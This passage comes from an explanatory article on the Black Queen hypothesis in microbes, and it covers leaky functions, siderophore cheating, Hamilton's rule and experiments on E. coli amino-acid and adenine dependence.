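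Changing the assumptions about growth moves the stopping point a little. If a slight shortage does less harm than under the linear rule, so that C is (1 − Rh)², helpers fall to 8.6 per cent. If the mutant can grow at half speed without help, they fall to 9.6 per cent. Helpers disappear entirely only if the mutant grows more than 98 per cent as fast alone as with full help, which means it hardly depends on them.

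### When helpers leak too much

The calculation also assumes that helpers always grow at full speed. Zomorrodi and Segrè dropped that assumption in *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* (2017). They used computer models built from the genomes of yeast and *E. coli*. Each model lists the chemical reactions a cell can carry out and calculates the fastest growth its nutrients allow. The researchers calculated how fast producers and non-producers would grow together, then looked for Nash equilibria, which are combinations in which neither partner could grow faster by switching to the other type.

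The first test of the method used yeast that lives on sucrose. Producers make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose at the cell surface, and much of the resulting sugar drifts away to other cells. Earlier experiments had found three outcomes, and the model reproduced all of them. Producers dominated when the enzyme took little energy to make and they captured much of the sugar. Producers and non-producers coexisted under intermediate conditions. When the enzyme took a lot of energy or producers captured little of the sugar, non-producers took over and the community collapsed.

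The *E. coli* models gave similar results for the 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. For each one, non-producers took over when leakage exceeded a certain level. Below that level, the final shares of producers and non-producers did not depend on their starting shares, as expected if there is a stable stopping point.

Collapse is possible because a helper that gives away too much cannot sustain its own growth, even when helpers are rare. In the 2012 formulas, by contrast, the last helpers always have the advantage. Frequency dependence therefore protects a function only if helpers keep enough of the benefit for themselves. Peroxide removal probably meets this condition, because the enzyme works inside the helper's own cell.

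Zomorrodi and Segrè expected leakage in nature to stay below the dangerous level. Published measurements loosely fit this, because *E. coli* tends to leak less of the amino acids that take more resources to make. But nobody had compared natural leakage with the calculated thresholds. The model also tracks only each type's share of the population, not changes in total population size, which could shift the balance.

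### When another species supplies the good

A mutant's ancestor can die out completely if other species do the work. Suppose that unrelated organisms provide a fraction E of what the mutant needs. Its loss becomes

C = 1 − E − Rh

and the stopping point becomes h = (1 − B − E) / R. If B is still 0.02 and R is still 10, outside helpers that meet half the need reduce the species' own helpers to 4.8 per cent. If they meet more than 98 per cent of it, the mutant has the advantage even when no helpers of its own species remain, so nothing stops the ancestor from disappearing. Morris and colleagues add the condition that the outside helpers do not compete directly with the mutant and its ancestor. Otherwise the spreading mutants might displace their own suppliers.

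Yeast shows the effect even when no organism provides the supply. When experimenters added glucose to the sucrose medium, non-producers relied less on their neighbours, and the producers became rarer and eventually vanished. Zomorrodi and Segrè's model also reproduced this.

Any species in a community might lose the function first. *Market forces determine the distribution of a leaky function* (Adkins-Jablonsky, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested whether chance decides which one keeps it. The experiment used two types of *E. coli* as stand-ins for species, one living on the sugar mannose and the other on galactose. Both carried a plasmid with a gene for an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic ampicillin. Cells without this resistance quickly invaded both types, and resistant and sensitive cells then coexisted for 500 generations.

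In 15 of 18 replicate communities, however, one type lost all its resistant cells, and it was always the galactose type. Resistance burdened both types equally without antibiotic. But the mannose type was more sensitive to ampicillin without the plasmid, so it gained more from keeping the gene. In the 2012 formulas, B was the same for both types, while C was higher for the mannose type.

Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues compare this to comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. The mannose type became the sole helper because it had the most to lose by stopping, whether or not it was better at destroying ampicillin. Outside the laboratory, chance may matter more. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* points out that species with larger populations or higher mutation rates are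 more likely to become beneficiaries, because they produce mutants without the gene sooner.

### No reserve against a fall in supply

At the stopping point in the illustration, beneficiaries receive 98 per cent of what they need. When every cell was a helper, the supply was ten times the need. Selection removes this surplus because it acts only on how fast cells grow now. A mutant that brings the community closer to a shortage still outgrows its relatives until the shortage begins.

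Beneficiaries' growth also slows with little warning. They grow at full speed while helpers decline from 100 to 10 per cent of the community, and all of the slowing that stops this decline occurs between 10 and 9.8 per cent.

Suppose each helper's output then suddenly halves, so R drops from 10 to 5. The supply falls to 49 per cent of the need, and beneficiaries grow at about half speed. The new stopping point is 19.6 per cent helpers. If the helpers keep growing normally and compete with the beneficiaries for the same space and food, their share reaches about 18 per cent after four doublings. The balance can therefore recover fairly quickly if a shortage only slows growth, but it may not have time if the shortage kills, as a large dose of peroxide kills *Prochlorococcus* within two days.

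Recovery is also less certain when the helpers are another species with a different food supply. They do not necessarily multiply when the beneficiaries decline, because the two were not competing for food. In the ocean, the bacteria that remove peroxide may depend on *Prochlorococcus* for much of their food, so its decline could leave them with less.

The supply of help fell in the laboratory when researchers grew *Prochlorococcus* with its helper *Alteromonas* at 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, nearly twice the present atmospheric level. *Alteromonas* reduced the activity of its catalase genes, and *Prochlorococcus* grew poorly. *Coevolution of marine phytoplankton and Alteromonas bacteria in response to pCO2* tested whether evolution would restore the help, as the researchers had thought it might. Instead, *Alteromonas* became less able to protect *Prochlorococcus*, while *Prochlorococcus*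 became less likely to die when grown alone. A beneficiary can thus regain some independence after a supply falls, at least if it survives long enough to evolve.

### Separation in space

The nitrogen-fixation experiment showed that a dependent mutant that would lose to its ancestor in a well-mixed community can survive if the two are partly separated. Schakel and colleagues separated them by injecting strains that could not swim into vials of very soft gel. They put the dependent mutant and the species that leaked ammonium on one side, and the mutant's self-sufficient ancestor on the other.

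The team mixed the mutant and its ancestor in many different proportions and measured whether the mutant's share had risen or fallen after six days. The share tended to rise when the mutant was rare and fall when it was very common, with the turning point at a mutant share of 77 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 98). In liquid left standing, where the strains mixed more freely, the ancestor won. Stirring the gel beforehand, which allowed the strains to spread further, also removed most of the mutant's protection.

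Simulations suggested that separation worked because the mutant used up the glucose around it before many of its ancestor's cells arrived, so they could not take over the area even though they could grow faster. Being close to the supplier mattered less. The mutant could still persist, though at only about 7 per cent, when it was alone on one side of the vial and the ancestor shared the other side with the supplier.

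Because another species supplied the ammonium, the 2012 paper would have predicted that a successful mutant would eliminate its ancestor. In this experiment the two should coexist, which would preserve a strain that can live without the supplier. Separation in space might therefore protect some independent strains that a well-mixed community would lose. The evidence is limited because the team inferred coexistence from a single round of growth and did not follow the strains over many generations.

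Space can also limit how long beneficiaries last. Takeuchi, Fullmer and colleagues (2024), in *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, simulated cells that share a product only with near neighbours. The average age of the non-producing lineages levelled off at about 3,000 generations because new ones kept arising from producers and replacing the old. The new lineages probably had the advantage because they started out next to a producer. If real communities behave this way, a beneficiary population of steady size may consist of many short-lived lineages that arise from producers and depend on them for the product.

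### Shooting the moon

The stopping point applies to one function at a time. When a community depends on several functions, the same few species might end up performing many of them, which Morris and colleagues called "shooting the moon".

A beneficiary can gain by dropping a function that a helper does better to keep, because its earlier losses make the next saving proportionally larger. If dropping a second function would save a helper 2 per cent of its iron, a beneficiary that has already halved its requirement would save 4 per cent. If dropping it also slowed growth by 3 per cent in both, only the beneficiary's mutants could spread. The species that still perform the first function will therefore tend to keep the second one too. They need more resources than their neighbours and are likely to be rare, but the community depends on them. Morris and colleagues say this dependence gives them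 "job security", and compare them to keystone species, which are much more important to a community than other species of similar abundance.

Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues reached a different prediction when they used a model to extend their 2021 experimental result to several leaky functions. They found that comparative advantage could spread the work fairly evenly among species. Shooting the moon requires differences in B to build up, whereas in the experiment B was equal and differences in C decided the result. For functions that save very little, even a doubled B is tiny, so differences in C seem more likely to decide which species keeps the function. However, the experiment involved only one function, so it cannot settle whether B or C matters more.

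Fullmer, Soucy and Gogarten (2015), in *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource*, extended the idea of shared work to what they call the strong Black Queen hypothesis, in which no cell keeps every function and each is a helper for some functions and a beneficiary for others. They note that *Prochlorococcus* as a whole has an estimated 58,000 different genes, while each cell has only about 2,000. This is consistent with their idea but weak evidence for it, because viruses and the random uptake of DNA also create differences between genomes, and most of those genes need not have leaky functions.

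Fullmer and colleagues also identify population bottlenecks as a condition that favours shooting the moon. If only a few cells survive a disaster or reach a new place, one that performs every function can found a population by itself, whereas a lone beneficiary will probably die. Under the strong hypothesis, several different types would have to arrive together. Species that often pass through bottlenecks are therefore under selection to keep functions they could lose in a large, stable community.

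## Iron-scavenging molecules and the difference from cheating

Siderophores are small molecules that many microbes secrete to capture iron. Iron dissolves poorly in water that contains oxygen, so cells often run short of it. A siderophore binds iron outside the cell, and a matching receptor on the cell surface brings the iron in. Any cell with that receptor can use the iron, whether or not it made the siderophore. The producer may belong to another species. *Probiotic paradox*, for example, describes a disease-causing marine bacterium that thrives on a siderophore from *Bacillus velezensis*. Morris and colleagues count siderophores among the likely Black Queen functions. They mention bacteria that nobody could grow in the laboratory until they were grown alongside a siderophore producer.

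A cell that benefits from peroxide-free water leaves the water just as clean for its neighbours, but iron that one cell takes up using siderophores is no longer available to others, including the cell that made them. Biologists therefore often use siderophores to study cheating, in which a non-producer benefits from a public good in a way that harms its producers.

### Marine bacteria that kept only the receptor

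Vibrios are marine bacteria that live in open water, on drifting particles and in animals. In *Public good dynamics drive evolution of iron acquisition strategies*, Cordero, Ventouras and colleagues (2012) tested 1,710 strains of vibrios and their close relatives from an estuary in Massachusetts for siderophores, using a blue dye that turns orange when these iron-scavenging molecules pull iron away from it. *Iron and the Ecology of Marine Microbes* (Ventouras, 2013) reports that 1,012 strains grew in the test and 394 of them, about 40 per cent, made siderophores. Even very close relatives included both producers and non-producers. But three groups consisted almost entirely of producers, and two of these live in animals, where they probably need iron to get established.

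The team then examined 61 genomes. In the strains related to *Vibrio splendidus*, the genes for making a siderophore normally sit next to the gene for its receptor. Many non-producers had lost the production genes but kept the receptor gene intact. If these strains had stopped needing siderophores, the receptor genes should have decayed too.

Growth tests confirmed that the receptors worked. When the researchers added a chemical that locks up iron, two producers grew normally but two non-producers grew poorly. Adding either the matching siderophore or cell-free fluid from a producer's culture restored the non-producers' growth. On a plate, another non-producer formed colonies only near a producer.

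The number of non-producers overstates how often the genes were lost. Strains on different branches of the family tree had the same arrangement of genes around one siderophore receptor, which suggests that the arrangement arose once and then spread. The strains therefore can't all count as separate cases of selection for the loss.

Non-producers were more common among strains from particles larger than 0.064 millimetres, while producers were more common among free-living strains. Cordero and colleagues suggest that cells on large particles always have many close neighbours to rely on, whereas free-living populations alternate between blooms and sparse periods. These bottlenecks favour cells that can obtain iron alone. Another possible explanation is that large particles contain more iron. The team considers this insufficient because the non-producers kept their siderophore receptors, but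 a strain could benefit from both extra iron and its neighbours' siderophores.

Bruce, Cooper and colleagues (2017) found non-producers of one siderophore within a cubic centimetre of producers in natural soil, close enough to interact. But *Variation in Siderophore Biosynthetic Gene Distribution and Production* reports that wild *E. coli* strains with a siderophore receptor always had the matching production genes. This may be because siderophores spread poorly through gut mucus, so a non-producer there would get too few.

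### When a beneficiary is a cheater

Cordero and colleagues call the vibrio non-producers cheaters, but they measured only what the non-producers gained. Morris and colleagues argue that a beneficiary harms its helper only if the same resource limits both, because the beneficiary's extra growth then uses up something the helper needs. If different resources limit them, the helper may be unaffected.

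A clear case of cheating occurs in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather into a structure that releases spores. Most of the cells give up reproduction to form the structure's stalk and outer layer. Mutants that rarely give up reproduction produce more than their share of the spores, and as they spread, the population as a whole can produce fewer spores.

*Prochlorococcus* and the bacteria that remove peroxide could have a commensal relationship, in which one organism benefits and the other is unaffected. They could also have a by-product mutualism, in which each benefits from something the other does for its own growth. If losing genes allowed *Prochlorococcus* to grow faster, the bacteria that feed on its organic matter may have ended up with more food.

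Cheating, commensalism and mutualism describe how two organisms affect each other now, while Black Queen dependence describes how one came to need the other. A Black Queen beneficiary can therefore have any of these relationships with its helper, and the relationship can change. The first *Prochlorococcus* mutant without catalase, if it arose among cells that had the enzyme, would have competed with them for nutrients. "Cheater" might fit that mutant, but the word poorly describes its descendants' relationship with helpers that live on different food.

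In *Paradoxes in Leaky Microbial Trade*, Kallus, Miller and Libby (2016) instead classify the Black Queen hypothesis as exploitation, which they define as one organism making something that both use while the other makes things only for itself. Their classification is based on who makes and who uses each product, so a relationship can count as exploitation even if the producer grows just as well as before.

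The test of a shared limiting resource doesn't always give a yes-or-no answer. *How public can public goods be?* points out that several nutrients can limit growth at once in the open ocean. A siderophore producer short of both iron and nitrogen might lose only a little growth when a neighbour takes some of its iron.

Competition experiments can test for cheating more directly. *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia* describes a species that makes two siderophores, pyochelin and ornibactin. A mutant that made neither grew poorly alone when iron was scarce. In mixed cultures, it outcompeted a strain that made only pyochelin, but under all conditions it lost to a strain that made only ornibactin. So a strain that depends on a siderophore cannot always exploit its producers. To measure the harm to producers, researchers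 would also need to compare their growth with and without the non-producer. For the vibrios, cheating is likely where both types share a particle and iron limits both, but the 2012 study did not measure the harm.

### Hamilton's rule and the Black Queen condition

If non-producers can take iron without making siderophores, it needs explaining why production persists at all. Hamilton's rule gives one answer. With small letters, to keep them apart from the Black Queen B and C, it is

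rb > c

Here c is the reduction in the giver's fitness, b is the gain to the recipients, and r is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipients are than random members of the population to share the giver's gene variant. Suppose that making a siderophore slows a cell's growth by 2 per cent and speeds up its neighbours' growth by 5 per cent in total. At a relatedness of 0.5, rb is 0.025, which exceeds the c of 0.02, so selection favours production. At 0.3, rb is 0.015, and selection opposes production unless the cell also gains from its own siderophores.

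The Black Queen condition, B > C, applies to a mutant that stops producing siderophores. In the same example the mutant saves 2 per cent, so it spreads if its neighbours' siderophores leave it less than 2 per cent short of full growth. Relatedness doesn't appear in this condition, but it can affect C. Where relatives stay close together, a non-producer soon has its own descendants as neighbours. They supply no siderophores, so C rises and the mutant stops spreading. The two rules can therefore give the same prediction for a population.

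According to *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, a trait counts as cooperation only if selection maintains it at least partly because it benefits others. A Black Queen function need not meet this condition. Peroxide removal persists because it protects the cell that does it, and would persist even if no neighbour benefited. Siderophores are harder to classify, because a producer recovers some of the iron itself and its relatives may take up much of the rest.

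New non-producers can also appear more easily where relatives live close together. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* compared *Pseudomonas* bacteria from soil and ponds. These bacteria make many versions of one siderophore, and each version needs a matching receptor. In soil, siderophores mostly helped close relatives of the producer, while in ponds they mostly helped more distant strains. The proposed explanation is that a new non-producer in soil inherits the right receptor and stays near the producers it came from. Under the same explanation, pond bacteria mix more, so a non-producer there may have to acquire the receptor gene from another strain.

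### When supply preserves a gene

In *Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies*, Chuang, Behringer and colleagues (2026) tested whether two species that feed each other lose genes more readily together than alone. They found that the species lost genes less readily together for both functions where they had expected losses.

The two species were *E. coli* and *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, a bacterium that gets energy from light and that researchers had engineered to release ammonium. Without oxygen, *E. coli* ferments glucose into organic acids and other products, which *R. palustris* uses as its source of carbon. *R. palustris* converts nitrogen gas into ammonium, which *E. coli* needs when no other nitrogen source is available. *R. palustris* also releases adenine, a building block of DNA that *E. coli* can take up.

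The team set up ten replicates of each species alone and ten of the two together. They kept all the cultures in the light without oxygen and moved 2.5 per cent of each to fresh medium every week, which allowed about five generations per transfer. They gave each species grown alone the nutrients its partner would have supplied, though *R. palustris* still fixed its own nitrogen. The *E. coli* cultures ran for 650 generations, the mixed cultures for 732 and the *R. palustris* cultures for 803.

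The researchers sequenced DNA from whole populations at several points in time. They counted mutations that appeared in only one type of culture, persisted through the last two samples and ended up in more than a tenth of the population. *R. palustris* had 167 of these mutations when alone and 43 with its partner, while *E. coli* had 31 when alone and 132 with its partner. Living with another species had no consistent effect on the number of mutations.

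Mutations in the siderophore genes of *R. palustris* became common in several of the cultures where it lived alone, but did not become more common in the cultures it shared with *E. coli*. The team suggests that these mutants were cheaters living on their relatives' siderophores, but did not test this. One siderophore gene in *R. palustris* was only 20 per cent as active with *E. coli* as without it. Adding dissolved iron to *R. palustris* alone reduced the gene's activity to 3 per cent, so *E. coli* probably made iron easier to obtain. *R. palustris* has receptors for several siderophores but genes for making only one, and it may have used those of *E. coli*. In the mixed cultures, *E. coli* increased the activity of one of its own siderophore genes 3.3-fold, possibly because it was losing iron to *R. palustris*.

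The adenine results were similar. Making adenine takes a lot of energy, so the team expected some *E. coli* in the mixed cultures to stop making it. They tested 40 isolates from these cultures and found no adenine auxotrophs. Auxotrophs could still have made up about 7 per cent of the cells and been missed in a sample of 40, but the sequencing also revealed no mutations in the genes for this pathway.

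*E. coli* in the mixed cultures had already turned down its pathway for making adenine. The activity of *purH*, one of the genes in the pathway, was 20 per cent of its level in *E. coli* grown alone. Adding adenine to *E. coli* grown alone reduced the gene's activity to 12 per cent, which suggests that adenine from *R. palustris* caused the fall in the mixed cultures. Most of the burden of a gene comes from using it, so a cell gains little by losing a gene it has already turned down. If the fully active pathway took 2 per cent of a cell's limiting resource, for example, losing it would save 2 per cent at full activity but only about 0.4 per cent at 20 per cent activity. A mutant with a 1 per cent disadvantage from relying on outside adenine would spread in the first case and decline in the second.

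Chuang and colleagues also tested whether losing *purH* would help the original strain by deleting the gene. Even with plenty of adenine, the mutant grew no faster than its parent, and its share did not rise when the two competed alongside *R. palustris*. This is good evidence that losing the gene brought no advantage. There is weaker evidence that reduced gene activity was the reason, because the team did not force the gene to stay active and test whether the mutant would then win.

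The cultures also differed in what limited their growth. Species grown alone ran out of nutrients between transfers, whereas the mixed cultures still had food but grew slowly because of acid. *E. coli* became dependent more often without a partner. Of 40 isolates from its single-species cultures, 10 could not grow in the basic medium, and adding adenine restored growth in four of them. The team doesn't know why. Different types of *E. coli* may have begun to feed each other, or mutations in a gene that affects many others may have disabled several pathways at once. Dependence can also arise without a living supplier. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* describes populations that came to need citrate as an iron carrier to grow at their best on glucose.

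*E. coli* in the mixed cultures apparently became better at using adenine without losing the ability to make it. Some populations carried up to 40 copies of a stretch of DNA that includes a gene for adenine uptake, and several isolates grew more when given adenine. Making the uptake gene alone more active did not help, so neighbouring genes or other mutations may also matter.

A cell that turns a gene down gets most of the saving and can turn the gene up again if the supply stops. Black Queen losses should therefore be more likely for functions that cells can't adjust. But the experiment lasted only about 700 generations, and a gene that a cell hardly uses may still decay over a much longer time. Kallus and colleagues modelled cells that can make two essential compounds and adjust how much of each they produce. When the compounds leaked between two types of cell, each type often made more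 of the one it produced more efficiently, and sometimes stopped making the other. The researchers suggest that these cells, which can still make both compounds, could later lose genes and come to depend on each other.

### Adenine poisoning as a false sign

In earlier mixed cultures with a different *E. coli* strain, mutations in the genes for making adenine did appear at low frequency. These may not have been Black Queen losses, even though *R. palustris* was supplying the adenine, because adenine slows this *E. coli* strain's growth. Its faulty *rph* gene upsets the balance between two kinds of DNA building block when adenine is present.

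Chuang and colleagues found that either repairing *rph* or deleting *purH* removed the harmful effect. The deletion made the strain dependent on outside adenine but also protected it from that adenine. Selection therefore probably favoured the mutations for this protection rather than for saving resources. The strain in the 2026 experiment had a repaired *rph* gene, and no such mutations appeared in its mixed cultures.

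A mutant that grows faster than its ancestor with a compound present and fails without it can thus look like a Black Queen beneficiary without being one. Researchers also need to check whether the compound slows the ancestor's growth. Such inhibition may be common. In a large survey of soil bacteria, DNA building blocks inhibited many isolates and were therefore left out of the growth medium.

### When leaking helps the leaker

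In the cases so far, leakage has either harmed the helper or made no difference to it. *The advantage of leakage of essential metabolites and resultant symbiosis* (Yamagishi, Saito and Kaneko, 2019) uses mathematical models to show that a cell can sometimes grow faster by leaking compounds it needs.

In their simplest model, a cell turns a nutrient into two products. One provides material for making enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery. The other is a precursor, which an enzyme turns into the bulk of the cell. The growth rate is

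μ = k × m × e

where m is the concentration of the precursor, e is the concentration of the enzyme and k is a constant. The same enzyme also helps to make the material for more enzyme, so the first branch reinforces itself and can take too much of the nutrient. If the cell leaks some of that material, it makes less enzyme and more nutrient goes to the precursor. Growth rises if the gain in m outweighs the loss in e.

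Leaking the precursor itself can also help a cell grow. Growth dilutes the molecules inside a cell by spreading them through a larger volume. With less precursor, growth at first slows, so the enzyme is diluted less. Since the enzyme promotes its own production, its concentration can then rise by more than the precursor's has fallen. If the precursor falls by 10 per cent and the enzyme rises by 20 per cent, growth increases by 8 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. In the model, leaking the precursor increases growth under a wider range of conditions when nutrients are scarce.

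Yamagishi and colleagues proved that leakage can speed up growth only if some reactions start from two or more molecules, as when an enzyme acts on another molecule. They also generated random networks of such reactions. When the networks had 20 chemicals and between 1.5 and 3 reactions per chemical, more than half contained at least one chemical whose leakage increased growth.

That proportion is weak evidence of how common the effect is in real cells, because the random networks all used the same reaction rates and evolution had not tuned them. A real cell with an overactive pathway could turn it down, as *E. coli* did with adenine, and would then gain less from leaking. The researchers name amino acids among the likely candidates, although *E. coli* leaks little of them.

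If the effect is real, it changes the helper's position more than the beneficiary's. A helper that grows faster when it leaks the compound has no advantage in leaking less, so its neighbours can rely on a steadier supply. A neighbour could still gain by losing its own genes for the compound, as long as B exceeded C.

The effect also complicates the test for cheating. As a leaked compound builds up outside the cell, further leakage becomes harder, so a neighbour that consumes it helps the leaker. In the models, two types of cell living on the same nutrient could both grow faster together than alone. Sharing a limiting resource therefore doesn't prove that a beneficiary harms its helper. The advantage disappeared when the compound broke down quickly or spread through a large volume, because too little of it then reached the consumer.

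To test whether leaking a compound helps cells, Yamagishi and colleagues propose holding its concentration outside the cells at different levels and measuring how fast the cells grow. If leakage helps, growth should slow as the outside concentration rises. Growth would also slow if the compound were harmful, as adenine is to some strains of *E. coli*, so the experiment would also have to rule out poisoning.

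## Amino-acid dependence in Escherichia coli

Researchers can fairly easily use amino acids to test when a mutant benefits from relying on an outside supply. *E. coli* can make all 20 from sugar and a few mineral salts, but deleting a single gene can make it dependent on an outside source of one. Researchers can then add a known amount of that amino acid to the medium, or leave it out so that the mutant must rely on its neighbours. These mutants, called auxotrophs, have generally done well when researchers supplied the amino acids, but it is much less clear that neighbouring cells leak enough for a mutant to benefit from losing its genes.

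### What an auxotroph saves and how to measure it

A cell uses carbon, nitrogen and energy to make an amino acid. It also has to make the enzymes for each step, which occupies ribosomes that could be making other proteins. Some amino acids take much more energy per molecule than others. *High synthetic cost-amino acids reduce member interactions of acetate-degrading methanogenic microbial community* lists methionine, lysine, isoleucine, arginine, tyrosine and phenylalanine among those that take more energy to make.

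When an amino acid is available outside the cell, *E. coli* turns down the genes for making it but doesn't shut them off completely. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (Ramesh, Fara and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an auxotroph with plenty of amino acids grows faster because it saves the resources this remaining gene activity would use.

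The usual way to measure the advantage is to let the mutant and its ancestor compete in the same flask. D’Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, mixed about 100,000 cells of each in a millilitre of medium. Only one of the two strains could use the sugar arabinose, so their colonies turned different colours on plates containing arabinose and a dye. The researchers counted the colonies at the start and after 24 hours. For each strain they calculated its growth over the day,

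m = ln(N₂₄ / N₀)

where N₀ and N₂₄ are the numbers of cells at the start and the end. The relative fitness of the mutant is its m divided by the ancestor's.

Suppose the ancestor multiplies 100-fold in a day and the mutant 160-fold. Their values of m are 4.61 and 5.08, so the mutant's relative fitness is 1.10. A mixture that started with equal numbers of each would end the day with 1.6 mutants for every ancestor. Relative fitness measured this way covers the whole day, including the delay before growth starts and the slowdown when nutrients run out, whereas a growth rate measured under a microscope usually covers only steady growth.

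### Engineered mutants and cross-feeding pairs

Several studies published in 2014 used engineered auxotrophs, mutants that cannot make a compound they need to grow. In one of them, *Less is more*, D'Souza and colleagues argued that selection could explain why so many bacteria have lost genes for making essential compounds. These mutants can outcompete the unmodified strain, or wild type, when the medium contains enough of the missing compound. The advantage can be fairly large. Ramesh and colleagues later found that three *E. coli* auxotrophs grew about 7 per cent faster than the wild type.

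Pande and colleagues built pairs of strains that fed each other. Each strain was unable to make one amino acid but released extra of the one its partner needed. Such a pair can do well if each strain saves more resources by not making one amino acid than it uses to overproduce the other. Each strain did better when it was rare, and this frequency-dependent selection helped keep both in the culture.

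Germerodt, Bohl and colleagues (2016), in *Pervasive Selection for Cooperative Cross-Feeding in Bacterial Communities*, used growth measurements from strains of this kind in a computer model of cells on a grid. They scaled the ratio of benefit to cost so that the measured value was 1, then varied it, with no amino acids added from outside. Below 0.8, the wild type took over. Between 0.8 and 1, the wild type, the cross-feeding strains and auxotrophs that gave nothing in return all coexisted. Above 1, the wild type died out, and above 1.05 the cross-feeders displaced the other auxotrophs as well. The measured ratio was therefore right at the threshold for displacing the wild type, and a modest rise in the burden of overproduction would have let the wild type take over instead.

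The model's results also depended on how far amino acids spread. When they stayed close to the cells that released them, the cross-feeders grew in clusters, with the non-contributing auxotrophs confined to the edges. Adding amino acids to the whole grid removed the need for partners and favoured the non-contributing auxotrophs.

These cross-feeders released unusually large amounts of amino acids. *E. coli* doesn't normally secrete them, according to *Adaptive Evolution of Synthetic Cooperating Communities Improves Growth Performance*, although starving and dying cells release some. In another 2014 study, Mee and colleagues made 14 auxotrophs, each unable to make a different amino acid. Only 10 of the 91 possible pairs grew by feeding each other, by the criteria of *Assumptions on decision making and environment can yield multiple steady states*. Two auxotrophs with complementary needs usually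 can't keep each other growing without further changes.

### Two thousand generations with and without amino acids

The engineered strains showed that losing a gene can be an advantage, but not whether such mutants would arise and spread without engineering. D'Souza and Kost tested this with 16 populations of *E. coli* that could initially make every amino acid. Eight grew in a medium containing all 20 amino acids, and eight in the same medium without them. Every day the researchers moved about 1,000 cells from each population into a millilitre of fresh medium, where they multiplied to about a million in roughly ten generations. The experiment ran for 2,000 generations.

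At five points, the researchers grew 1,000 colonies from each population on plates with amino acids and copied them onto plates without any. They counted colonies that failed to grow on the second set as auxotrophs. They then used 20 further media, each lacking one amino acid, to find out what each auxotroph needed.

In the populations that received amino acids, the results were:

| Generation | Populations with auxotrophs | Share of cells in those populations |
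|---|---|---|
| 250 and 500 | 0 of 8 | None found |
| 1,000 | 4 of 8 | 0.8 to 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 2 of 8 | 5.7 to 20% |
| 2,000 | 6 of 8 | 0.6 to 7.5% |

By the end, 75 per cent of the supplied populations contained auxotrophs, though always as a minority. These auxotrophs needed ten amino acids on average, and some needed all 20.

Three of the eight populations without added amino acids also produced auxotrophs. These mutants made up nearly 2 per cent of one population at generation 500 and about 1 per cent of the other two at generation 1,500. They needed only one or two amino acids on average, of which the researchers could identify only leucine, lysine and tryptophan. D'Souza and Kost suggest that the other cells could spare these because they take relatively few resources to make, though lysine is on the list above of amino acids that take many.

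### Evidence that selection favoured the loss

The researchers took 28 auxotrophs from the supplied populations and grew each in competition with the original strain. The auxotrophs were fitter than the original strain when the medium contained amino acids and less fit when it did not. Auxotrophs from different populations had also lost similar sets of abilities, which would be unlikely if the mutations had spread by chance alone.

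However, the cells that could still make every amino acid had also improved over the 2,000 generations, and they beat the ancestor with or without added amino acids. An evolved auxotroph could therefore have beaten the ancestor because of other useful mutations. To separate the effects, D'Souza and Kost put 13 mutations found only in auxotrophs into the original strain, one at a time. They found that seven caused auxotrophy, and four of those seven raised fitness when amino acids were present. The other three had no clear effect on fitness, though one came close to showing one. As with the deletions that Koskiniemi and colleagues rebuilt in *Salmonella*, some may have been useful only in combination with other mutations.

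It is less certain that the advantage came from saving resources. The auxotrophs might also have used amino acids as food, or the mutations might have redirected other parts of metabolism. Amino acids also slowed the early growth of four of the eight founding populations, so some mutations could have spread because they reduced this harm, as the loss of adenine production probably did in one *E. coli* strain. The experiment didn't test that possibility.

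The case for selection is weaker in the populations without added amino acids. The researchers sequenced two auxotrophs from these populations, and both had the same mutation in *rpoB*, which encodes part of the machinery that reads genes. When they put this mutation into the ancestor, it gave no significant advantage, even with amino acids present.

D'Souza and Kost also apply their result to bacteria that live inside insects, where drift is the standard explanation for much gene loss. They note that about 1,000 of these bacteria often pass from one host to the next, roughly as many as the researchers transferred each day in their experiment. Selection can act strongly in a population of that size. Even if the effective population is only 1,000, a 5 per cent advantage gives an Nₑ × s of 50. Drift therefore need not explain every gene loss in these bacteria, though the calculation doesn't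 show that selection caused any particular loss.

### Why the auxotrophs did not take over

A beneficial mutation often spreads until every cell carries it, which biologists call a selective sweep. Koskiniemi and colleagues saw deletions sweep through *Salmonella* populations in rich medium. But the *E. coli* auxotrophs stayed rare because their advantage disappeared as they became more common.

D'Souza and Kost showed this by mixing auxotrophs with prototrophs from the same population at ratios of 1 to 100 and 100 to 1. The type that started out rare increased its share, both with and without added amino acids. Over five days of transfers, each type's advantage shrank as that type became more common. The ratio of the two types explained only 19 per cent of the variation in this advantage for strains from the supplied populations and 41 per cent for the others.

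Growth measurements suggest a reason. In fresh medium with amino acids, the auxotrophs started growing sooner than the prototrophs but stopped sooner, probably because they had used up the amino acids. The prototrophs could keep growing until the sugar ran out. Auxotrophs could also collect amino acids from neighbouring prototrophs, but as auxotrophs became more common, more of them would have had to share fewer suppliers.

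Evolution seems to have improved this supply. Auxotrophs from the supplied populations grew about as well in medium without amino acids, beside the prototrophs they had evolved with, as they did alone in medium with amino acids. They generally grew less well beside the original strain. Either the evolved prototrophs released more amino acids or the auxotrophs had become better at collecting them from these neighbours.

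Chance also affected the number of auxotrophs. An auxotroph that makes up 1 per cent of a population contributes about ten cells (usually between 4 and 16) to a transfer of 1,000. One that makes up 0.1 per cent contributes one cell on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of contributing none. Rare auxotrophs could therefore easily disappear. But in one population they fell from 5.7 per cent at generation 1,500 to below the detectable level at generation 2,000, and chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. As in the catalase populations, new mutations may have shifted the balance between the two types.

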